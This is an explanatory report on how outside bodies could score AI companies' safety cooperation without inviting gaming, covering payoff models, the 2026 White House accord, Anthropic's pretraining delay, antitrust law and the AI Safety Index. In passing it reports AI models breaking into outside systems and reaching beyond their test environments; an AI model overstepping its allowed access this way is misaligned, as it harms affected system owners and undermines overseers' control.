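# Scoring AI Firms on Safety Cooperation Without Inviting Them to Game the Score

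## Why AI firms' safety cooperation is being scored

A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, but they also share a risk, because a serious accident at one of them can harm the public and bring regulation or public anger down on all of them. Some of the work that would lower this risk burdens the firm that does it, helps the whole industry, and has its full benefit only if rivals do it too. Examples of this cooperative safety behaviour include sharing reports of failures and keeping to a joint limit on how fast to release new models. Several outside organisations now grade AI companies on safety, and part of each grade rewards this kind of cooperation.

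### The cost of going first

Suppose that two firms, A and B, sell competing AI models. Each would earn 10 a year if safety cost nothing and there were no accidents. Careful development costs a firm 3 in testing, staff and later releases. If only one firm is careful, the other releases sooner and takes a further 1 in sales from it. Whenever a firm skips the safety work, both firms also lose an expected 2 each, because customers and legislators may not distinguish much between AI companies after an accident. These invented numbers are enough to calculate what each firm earns in the four possible cases.

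| | B is careful | B skips the work |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 7, B earns 7 | A earns 4, B earns 9 |
| **A skips the work** | A earns 9, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B is careful, A earns 7 by being careful too and 9 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 4 by being careful and 6 by skipping. A therefore earns 2 more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms skip and earn 6 each, though they would have earned 7 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public does worse still, since the table leaves out its losses from an accident.

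Suppose firms now receive a public score, and a good one is worth 3 a year to a firm because hospitals and banks prefer to buy from well-scored companies and engineers prefer to work for them. A careful firm then earns 10 when its rival is careful and 7 when its rival skips, while a firm that skips still earns 9 or 6. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases. A score worth only 1 would have changed nothing, because it has to make up at least the 2 that a firm gives up by being careful. A score is worth 0 if nobody buys, invests or legislates differently because of it.

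Most of the difficulty in scoring firms comes from gaming, which means raising a score by acts that do not improve what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a firm can get the good score with well-written policies and a helpful press office, at a cost of 1, while skipping the safety work. Against a careful rival, it then earns 9 + 3 − 1 = 11, compared with 10 for honest care. Against a rival that skips the work, it earns 8 instead of 7. Both firms therefore fake, and the risk of an accident is the same as it was without scoring. A bigger reward does not prevent this, because fakers receive it too. In this example, honest care wins only if the good score is worth more than 2 and faking it also costs more than 2. The first condition depends on the audience, and the second on how the scorer, the body that sets the criteria and issues the score, designs its work.

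### The parts of a score

A school mark illustrates the basic terms of scoring. A teacher wants to know how well a pupil can use French, which is the target quality. The teacher cannot observe this directly, so the mark is based on a vocabulary test, an essay and a short conversation. Each is an indicator, an observable item that counts towards the result.

Suppose the pupil gets 90 for vocabulary, 60 for the essay and 50 for the conversation. The teacher needs an aggregation rule to turn these three numbers into one. If vocabulary counts for half, the essay for 30% and the conversation for 20%, the pupil's score is 73. If the teacher swaps the weights of vocabulary and conversation, the score is 61, though the pupil's French hasn't changed. The school report then shows a B or a C. This letter is the headline grade, the only part most parents will remember. A pupil who learns the word list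 by heart the night before can raise the mark without being able to hold a simple conversation in French. This is a small case of a Goodhart effect, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the target quality once people work to raise it.

A score rates a pupil against a standard, while a ranking orders pupils against one another. A pupil can rise from fourth to second without learning anything if two others have a bad year. Ranking can also weaken incentives. If the reward of 3 in the two-firm example goes to whichever AI firm ranks higher, with an even split for a tie, a firm that switches from skipping to care gains only 1.5, whether it moves from last place to a tie or from a tie to first. That is less than the 2 it gives up, so the reward is too small, though it was large enough when attached to a score.

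For AI companies, the target quality is cooperative safety behaviour, and the indicators might include whether a company shared its incident reports or let outsiders test a model before release. There is much less agreement about which indicators to include and how to weight them than there is for French.

### September 2026: the calls to slow down and the White House accord

In September 2026 the heads of rival companies publicly described something close to the two-firm problem. In the days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, all said that development needed to slow down. As Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in the Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, any of them could in theory have slowed its own models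 at once. But competition had driven much of the progress, Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards very large share offerings, and the White House did not want to lose ground to China. The companies' proposals therefore depended on rivals acting together and, to an extent, on government.

In a long essay, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to each lab, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. But Amodei's plan for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress relied on the labs coordinating with government help, including a waiver of antitrust law that other companies disputed. This roughly fits the payoff table. Hosting evaluators costs a company little in sales, so one firm can go first. Slowing down costs much more, and Altman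 acknowledged this, saying that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and monitoring "have significant costs" but are well worth it.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which neither firm in the table would do. Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But OpenAI had reasons of its own. Its models had broken into outside systems, and on 29 September the New York Times reported that executives had brushed aside internal warnings months earlier, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that expects to bear most of the losses from its next accident has a selfish reason for care. In the two-firm example, if A's own expected loss from skipping rises from 2 to 5, care becomes A's better choice whatever B does. Cooperation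 is hardest when the damage falls mainly on others, or when a firm believes it will.

On the same day, 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the text asks for:

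1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
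4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of all of these and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord is voluntary and created no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It also committed the six companies to little that was new, since they had already put several of the practices in place, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.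 A company can easily promise to continue what it already does, but the promise may still be useful if it stops the company from quietly dropping the practice later.

There were no dates until 3 December, when the government's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed a timetable (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December requirement to hire one by signing a contract. A company that misses the December deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal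 notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

### Why promises without an enforcer call for a scorer

A signature with no penalty for skipping the work does not change the payoffs in the table. On both 28 September and 30 September, the payoff for skipping the work was 2 higher than for doing it.

Rivals can still keep promises to each other if they meet year after year. Suppose that A and B both start out careful, and that each stays careful until it learns that the other has cheated, after which it stops being careful for good. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year (9 instead of 7) and then loses 1 in every later year (6 instead of 7). If the other firm finds out within a year, a firm does better by keeping its promise as long as it values a unit of next year's profit at two-thirds or more of a unit of this year's. If finding out takes two years, the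 cheat collects the extra 2 twice and the threshold rises to about 82%, and if the other firm never finds out, cheating always pays.

Information could partly fill the gap the accord leaves. Most of the relevant conduct happens inside companies, where rivals, customers and legislators cannot see it. A regular score from an outside body would show each firm whether the others were keeping their word, which would help even if no customer cared about the result. The score would also give customers, investors and prospective staff something to act on, which is why a good score was worth 3 in the earlier example.

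The accord's own audits do not obviously do this job. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, had already warned in September, in comments to Huamani and Chan, that independent auditing would remain "company-controlled" until the companies' commitments were firm and public. Outsiders can therefore infer very little about which of the six companies is safer from the fact that all of them have hired auditors.

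Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risk. He may well be right that a score is weaker than a law. A fine of 3 for skipping the work would change firms' choices as surely as a reward of 3 for care, without depending on anyone's buying habits. But the United States is keeping to self-regulation for now, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and a private body can publish a score without waiting for Congress. A law would need much of the same groundwork, because a regulator also has to decide what counts as cooperation and how to check it.

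No official annual score of AI companies' safety cooperation is known to exist as of early December 2026. Current scorecards come from private bodies such as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an AI Safety Index. The nearest thing to an official scorer would be a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House AI task force, may let the industry set one up, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. It could probably see far more of the companies' internal work than a non-profit can, but it would be created by the firms it graded. How to design a cooperation score and who should issue it are therefore still open questions.

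## What counts as cooperative safety behaviour

Safety behaviour is cooperative if it meets three conditions: the firm gives something up to do it, it lowers risk across the industry, and it works fully only if rivals act too. A scorer has to define each condition exactly before it can choose indicators.

Cooperating on safety can take money and staff time, reduce sales, cause embarrassment or make lawsuits more likely. A scorer should count these burdens without subtracting any reward for cooperating. Otherwise, if a good score improved a firm's reputation enough to make up for them, the firm would no longer be giving anything up, and its behaviour would no longer count as cooperation.

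A firm's act lowers risk across the industry if it makes other companies' models less dangerous, not just its own. It can do this by giving rivals something they can use, such as a warning about a flaw, or by making it easier for them to be careful. When the two firms in the earlier example meet year after year, A's care keeps B careful, but only if B can find out about it.

An act that works fully only if rivals act too may still do some good when one firm acts alone. In the two-firm table, for instance, A's care lowers both firms' expected losses even when B takes none. Some joint acts, however, achieve nothing unless everyone takes part.

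### What the definition leaves out

A cooperation score measures what a company shares about safety, and is no guide to how safe its models are. A company that passes on every failure it finds deserves a higher score than one that builds the safest models on the market but tells its rivals nothing about how it did so. This holds even if the first company's models are worse and a hospital choosing a model might reasonably prefer the second company's.

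A cooperation score also excludes a firm's internal precautions, such as testing its own models or guarding their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Most of the commitments in the White House accord are of this kind. These precautions matter a great deal, and a general safety index should reward them, but they become cooperative only when rivals can learn from them or rely on them.

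Openness also differs from safety cooperation. A company that lets anyone download its model's weights is very open, but it loses the ability to block misuse with safeguards outside the model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) adds that users can cheaply train away the refusals built into such a model. Some information is better shared with a few people than with everyone, so a confidential warning to five rivals can be better cooperation than a blog post. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that sharing security weaknesses carries risks, whereas sharing safety hazards is critical to learning.

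Finally, doing what the law requires does not count as cooperation. By November 2025, according to Wei and Heim, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted requirements to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. A frontier developer should earn no credit for sending California a report the state demands, but it should earn credit for sending the same report to its rivals, who have no right to it. What counts as voluntary changes as new laws pass, and it may differ between firms. The simplest fair rule is to credit only what goes beyond the strictest law that binds any of the scored firms, though a firm then gets no credit for voluntarily doing what the law requires only of another firm.

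### The candidate acts

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways AI companies could work together, from joint testing to agreed pauses. For scoring, these fall into five types of action.

| Act | Who benefits | What it costs the firm | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and threats | Rivals with the same weakness, and their users | Staff time, embarrassment, legal exposure | That a channel exists, but seldom what passes through it |
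| Letting rivals or outsiders test models | The model's users, and other developers if the results come out | Staff time, later release, risk of leaks | Published results, but not the requests that the firm refused |
| Keeping jointly agreed limits | Everyone exposed to an accident, and rivals who want to be careful | Sales and perhaps a technical lead | Release dates, but hardly anything about training |
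| Publishing safety methods | Any developer, especially small ones | Research time and a head start | Everything except what the firm held back |
| Supporting common standards | Buyers, auditors and smaller developers | Staff time, and changes to its own practice if the standard is strict | Membership and public positions, but not private lobbying |

Keeping a joint limit requires the largest sacrifice of any act in the table and is among the hardest to see, while publishing methods requires fairly little and is almost entirely visible. A scorer that relied on public evidence would mostly reward acts that require little sacrifice.

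Wei and Heim count near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. Reporting near misses is probably a better test of cooperation than reporting actual harm, because serious harm to customers often becomes public anyway, while outsiders may never hear of a model that almost broke out of its test environment.

Threat sharing shows why the benefit of cooperation depends on rivals. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed large-scale attempts by Chinese labs to distil their models. Each company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service. Just Security quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, that the necessary information "is distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors". Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some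 safety information through the Forum, an industry body, but SpaceXAI is not a member, and Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. Outsiders can therefore check little beyond whether a company is a member.

Companies that test one another's models can find what Felstead calls "blind spots unique to individual labs". OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in a 2025 pilot. A test by an independent body, including the evaluators both companies now host, mainly protects users of the tested model, so it is close to an internal precaution. It becomes cooperative if the tester can publish its findings, because rivals then learn what to look for in their own models and whether their competitor is keeping its commitments.

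A joint limit might be a release date, a danger threshold in testing or a ceiling on how well a new model predicts text. Just Security discusses one that would work only if every firm took part. Three companies with comparable models might at first give them only to trusted partners, so that foreign labs cannot distil them. If one company then opens its model to the public, foreign labs can distil that one, and the other two have given up sales for nothing.

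Publishing safety methods saves other companies from repeating the work. Felstead's related proposals, sharing computing power for safety research and building joint models for testing, would help small labs more but also cost the donor more. Common standards are needed to compare companies, but a firm gives up little by supporting a standard that is no stricter than its current practice. A firm can also join a standards committee to weaken its work or to burden smaller competitors. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. A scorer should therefore look at whether a firm adopts the standard and give little weight to committee membership.

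### Three hard cases

Sharing incident reports counts as cooperation only when the reports are useful to the firms that receive them. Suppose a firm sends its rivals 300 reports in a year, nearly all of them trivial, and only 3 describe a flaw that the rivals also have. If each report takes two hours to read, every rival spends 600 hours to learn about three flaws. A firm that sent 10 reports, 6 of them useful, would have done twice as much good for a thirtieth of the reading time. A harmless near miss can reveal a dangerous flaw, so the scorer would do better to ask recipients which reports led them to change something than to judge usefulness by severity.

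Marking a firm down for each incident it reports would be just as wrong. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems are used both to learn from incidents and to punish the people responsible, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports. The US aviation regulator helped win the trust of people who report by handing its voluntary reporting scheme to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A lower score is a milder penalty than a fine, but a firm could also avoid it by not reporting.

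Safety research that also speeds up rivals is harder to judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research and later helped to turn language models into popular products. Suppose a firm publishes a method that cuts each new model's chance of a serious accident by a tenth, but also lets its rivals release 12 models a year instead of 10. If each model used to carry one unit of risk, then even though each is now safer, sharing the method raises the yearly total from 10 to 12 × 0.9 = 10.8, an increase of 8%.

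A scorer will rarely know how much a shared method would improve safety and how much it would speed up rivals. It can give full credit for work with little commercial use, such as a test for deception, and leave unscored any method that plainly helps both safety and commercial development. It should also accept a firm's decision to withhold such a method if the firm explains why, though firms will be tempted to use this excuse too often. Sharing the method in confidence with a few rivals doesn't help, because those are the companies it would speed up.

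In some joint acts, nobody can isolate one firm's contribution. Suppose again that three companies hold back comparable models, and that their restraint is worth 6 to the public if all three hold back and 0 otherwise. If all three do, each can claim that the whole 6 depended on it, and the claims add up to 18. If one company doesn't, the other two have contributed nothing, though they bore the full burden of holding back. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the group could have formed. It gives each company 2 if all three hold back, but gives nothing to the two that hold back if the third does not.

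It makes more sense to score each firm on whether it did its own part, regardless of the outcome. That works for restraint, and for a joint fund where the scorer can see who paid. When firms write a standard together, their contributions may be impossible to separate. The scorer can then give every participant the same mark, which raises their scores but doesn't help rank them against each other.

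### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects from teams that advance its models' abilities.

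Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How much the delay slows AI progress is a separate question.

A company that puts off one training run keeps working, because its engineers can still use the models they have. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give a similar reason for the limited effect of another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in its own AI research. Using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, less than three and a half times the delay from a wait more than four times as long. These figures do not carry over to the six weeks, because Anthropic put off pretraining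 once, whereas the wait recurs with every new model. They still show scorers that the length of a delay is a poor measure of its effect.

The delay may not have hurt Anthropic overall. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The same essay also proposed a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the delay. But if a scorer counts sacrifices before rewards, moving 100 engineers off work on the next model is a real sacrifice.

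The delay meets the rest of the definition less well. Aligning Anthropic's model better is an internal precaution. Better security has some wider benefit, since it helps prevent others from stealing the weights and using them to build a dangerous model. Beyond that, the delay lowers the risk from other companies' models only if those companies also slow down, and Anthropic acted without an agreement that they would. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal, which no single company can provide.

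The delay is mostly an internal precaution. A scorer could give Anthropic some credit for announcing it, because a rival that knows about it has slightly less reason to hurry, but should not award points for each week of delay. Outsiders cannot see when a company meant to begin training, so another firm could earn points by announcing a "delay" to a run that was late anyway.

### When cooperation looks like a cartel

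Anthropic decided on its own to delay, so it avoided a legal problem that joint delays raise. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, since scarcity lets them charge more or offer less for the same price. An agreement between AI companies to develop or release models more slowly can look like an agreement to limit output. Courts treat the clearest cases as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge others under a "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

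Just Security explains that safety is a weak defence under either test. One of the Chamber's experts made a similar point, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that case, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected this defence, which amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful.

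On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down, which they say will give subscribers less for their money. They say the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when Amodei published his slowdown essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement, not to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

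The claim looks hard to prove. Competitors may lawfully do the same thing at the same time, so the plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and public support for an essay is weak evidence of one. But a company can spend years and a lot of money defending a case it eventually wins, and this suit shows that its own customers can bring one. No ruling is known as of early December 2026.

Two months before the suit, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the Senate. Banks and Schiff are often described as proposing an exemption for threat sharing, but their bill goes further. It would exempt two kinds of conduct:

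- Companies could exchange information or assistance about listed AI security risks. These include theft or distillation by China and other named adversaries, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of human control over an AI system.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI in order to reduce those risks, provided that they first notify the Justice Department in writing.

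In both cases the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. The threat-sharing clause does not protect price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an exempt agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

A companion bill in the House attracted nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026), but the exemption is not known to have become law.

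Supporters argue that legal uncertainty alone keeps companies from cooperating. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and Meserole testified that the Forum's members had not even discussed how to counter distillation "given existing antitrust concerns". The Just Security article is partly advocacy, since it comes from people whose institute advised the bill's sponsors, but it makes a strong point that new guidelines, the alternative to the bill, could reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not stop private plaintiffs. The September suit has since provided an example. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in a statement released by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

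Opponents of an antitrust exemption distrust the companies, the lawmakers or both. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a statutory exemption. Their most common view was that existing law, with some official guidance, can distinguish honest safety work from a cartel. One feared that new technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name its experts, so their answers are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many antitrust lawyers accept them.

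The companies' own conduct supports both sides. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said in September that it had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The law evidently does not prevent all cooperation, but the legal risk varies greatly from act to act. Guidance may well be enough for sharing incident reports or testing one another's models. The case for legislation is much stronger for an agreed delay, which most resembles a restriction of output and which any subscriber can challenge in court.

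### What the law means for a score

A score must not reward conduct that may be unlawful. Sharing incidents, opening models to testers and publishing safety methods require no agreement about output, so a scorer can credit them now. Until legislation or a court ruling protects agreements between companies to limit output, a scorer should give no points for joining one and take none away for staying out. A scorer that set a common pace of release and marked down every company that exceeded it might look like the organiser of a cartel. Leaving out joint limits excludes the costliest act on the list and perhaps the most valuable. The scorer can still credit a company for keeping a public limit that it chose independently, if rivals can rely on that limit.

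If the bill became law, a scorer could start counting agreed delays, but it would have trouble learning about them because the Justice Department would have to withhold the companies' notices from the public. The bill does not expressly stop companies from publishing their own notices, so the scorer could give credit only to companies that publish them.

The scorer also has to avoid passing commercial information between rivals. To confirm a delay like Anthropic's, it would need to know when the company had planned to start training and perhaps how much computing power it had reserved. Rivals who learned this from a published table or a feedback meeting could adjust their own launches and prices, and the score would have helped them coordinate. The scorer therefore should not collect prices, costs or customer lists. If it needs a company's training or launch plans, it should keep them confidential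 and, once the model is out, publish only whether the company kept its commitment.

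## How today's AI company scorecards work

No known published scorecard measures cooperation alone. The most comprehensive general safety scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two research teams have used narrower methods. One scored companies' written safety policies, and the other scored their promises to the White House. The three mostly agree on which companies rank highest, but they measure different things and depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

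### The AI Safety Index, step by step

The Future of Life Institute publishes its Index twice a year. For the fourth edition, which came out in July 2026, it used 37 indicators, 35 of them carried over from the previous edition so that readers can follow a company over time. They fall into six domains:

- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators): how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
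- **Current Harms** (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and the record of serious incidents.
- **Safety Frameworks** (4): the company's written policy for identifying and handling extreme risks.
- **Existential Safety** (4): plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and Accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
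- **Information Sharing** (10): what the company discloses, which voluntary schemes it has joined and how it lobbies.

The Institute then chose nine companies, mainly by the strength of their models, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey on matters that rarely become public, such as whistleblowing rules and the internal use of unreleased models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for every earlier edition.

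Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, received the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. They graded against a description of each grade, so all nine companies could get an A. For a B in Information Sharing, for example, a company must share clear information on the main safety questions and publicly support most safety initiatives, though it may keep "some self-interest".

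The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might care most about incident reports and another about lobbying. This makes the grade harder to game, because a company cannot calculate how much one more signature would raise it, but outsiders cannot calculate that either. The Institute converts the letter grades to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, down to 0 for an F) and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. It then averages the six domain scores to get the total, so the ten indicators in Information Sharing together count for as much as the four in Existential Safety.

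### What the grades show

| Company | Total | Overall grade | Information Sharing | Existential Safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
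| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F | No |

The total is an average of six domain scores, so raising one domain by a full grade, say from C to B, adds 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so OpenAI would have to gain more than two full grades, in one domain or across several, to catch up. That lead is fairly solid, but Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything.

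A small change in a company's score can change its letter grade. The Institute seems to round down, because Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ (2.3) even though it is closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. If five reviewers graded OpenAI in a domain and one of them had graded it a full letter higher, its domain score would rise by 0.2 and its total by about 0.03, which would earn it a C+. The Institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the results table and a C+ in the accompanying text. xAI is also close to a cutoff. Raising its grade in one domain by a third of a letter would add 0.05 to its total, moving it from 0.65 to 0.70 and from an F to a D-.

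Because the Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers agreed. Their published comments show at least one disagreement, over how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation.

### The Information Sharing domain

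Most of the 37 indicators concern a company's own precautions. The ones closest to cooperation are spread over several domains, so readers can't tell from a company's total score how much it cooperates. Outside testing is in Risk Assessment, published safety research and support for outside researchers are in Existential Safety, and reporting incidents to other companies is in Information Sharing.

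Information Sharing is the domain closest to a cooperation grade, and companies do comparatively well in it. It is the best or joint-best domain for six of the nine companies, and the only one where Mistral scored above an F. Five of its ten indicators record whether a company has joined, signed or submitted something.

| Indicator | What meets it | Who met it |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Submitting answers about safety practices, for publication | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
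| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signing a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral; xAI for one chapter |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Signing a pledge to publish and follow a safety framework | All except DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud |
| The Institute's own survey | Returning it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai |
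| Superintelligence Statement (October 2025) | Endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Z.ai, through its chief executive |

If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, these five would make up half of the domain and a twelfth of the total. A company that went from F to A on all five would gain 0.33 points (4 ÷ 12), as much as Mistral's whole score.

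There is a good case for counting signatures and survey answers. A signature gives outsiders something to hold the company to. The Index's reviewers could criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause only because those companies had made pledges. Reviewers also learned something about Meta's attitude to regulation from its refusal to sign the EU Code. The survey produces facts that no public document contains, some of them unflattering. For example, OpenAI answered that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body when a model exceeds its own threshold for unacceptable risk. Because the Institute publishes the answers, a former employee could contradict a false one.

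The argument against crediting these acts is that they require little of companies and that some have little to do with safety. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, which oblige them to publish a safety framework, and neither had published one two years later. Returning the survey helps the scorer, not the public or rival companies, and it can help a company twice, through the indicator and through any good news in its answers. The five companies that replied hold the top five places. This doesn't prove that replying raised their grades, because companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it. But Z.ai, which replied, scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so the reply alone could have decided fifth place.

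The Superintelligence Statement is the weakest of the five indicators. The Institute organized the statement, so the indicator partly measures agreement with the Institute's politics. A company could report every near miss to its rivals and still think the prohibition the statement calls for is unwise. Z.ai earned credit because its chief executive signed, although the reviewers gave it an F for Existential Safety.

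The reviewers' discretion seems to have limited the damage. Mistral signed both the EU Code and the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek signed neither, yet each got a D-. One reviewer dismissed signatures by companies without a framework as "generic and used only as a reference". But this protection depends on who sits on the panel. It would be safer to use survey answers as evidence without awarding points for replying, and to credit a signature only once the company has done what it promised.

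The other five indicators require more. To score well on two of them, a company must publish its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and a detailed description of how the model should behave. Anthropic publishes both, OpenAI publishes only the description, and xAI publishes only some of its prompts. Outsiders can check these disclosures by reading them, though Anthropic leaves out the instructions for the tools its model can use.

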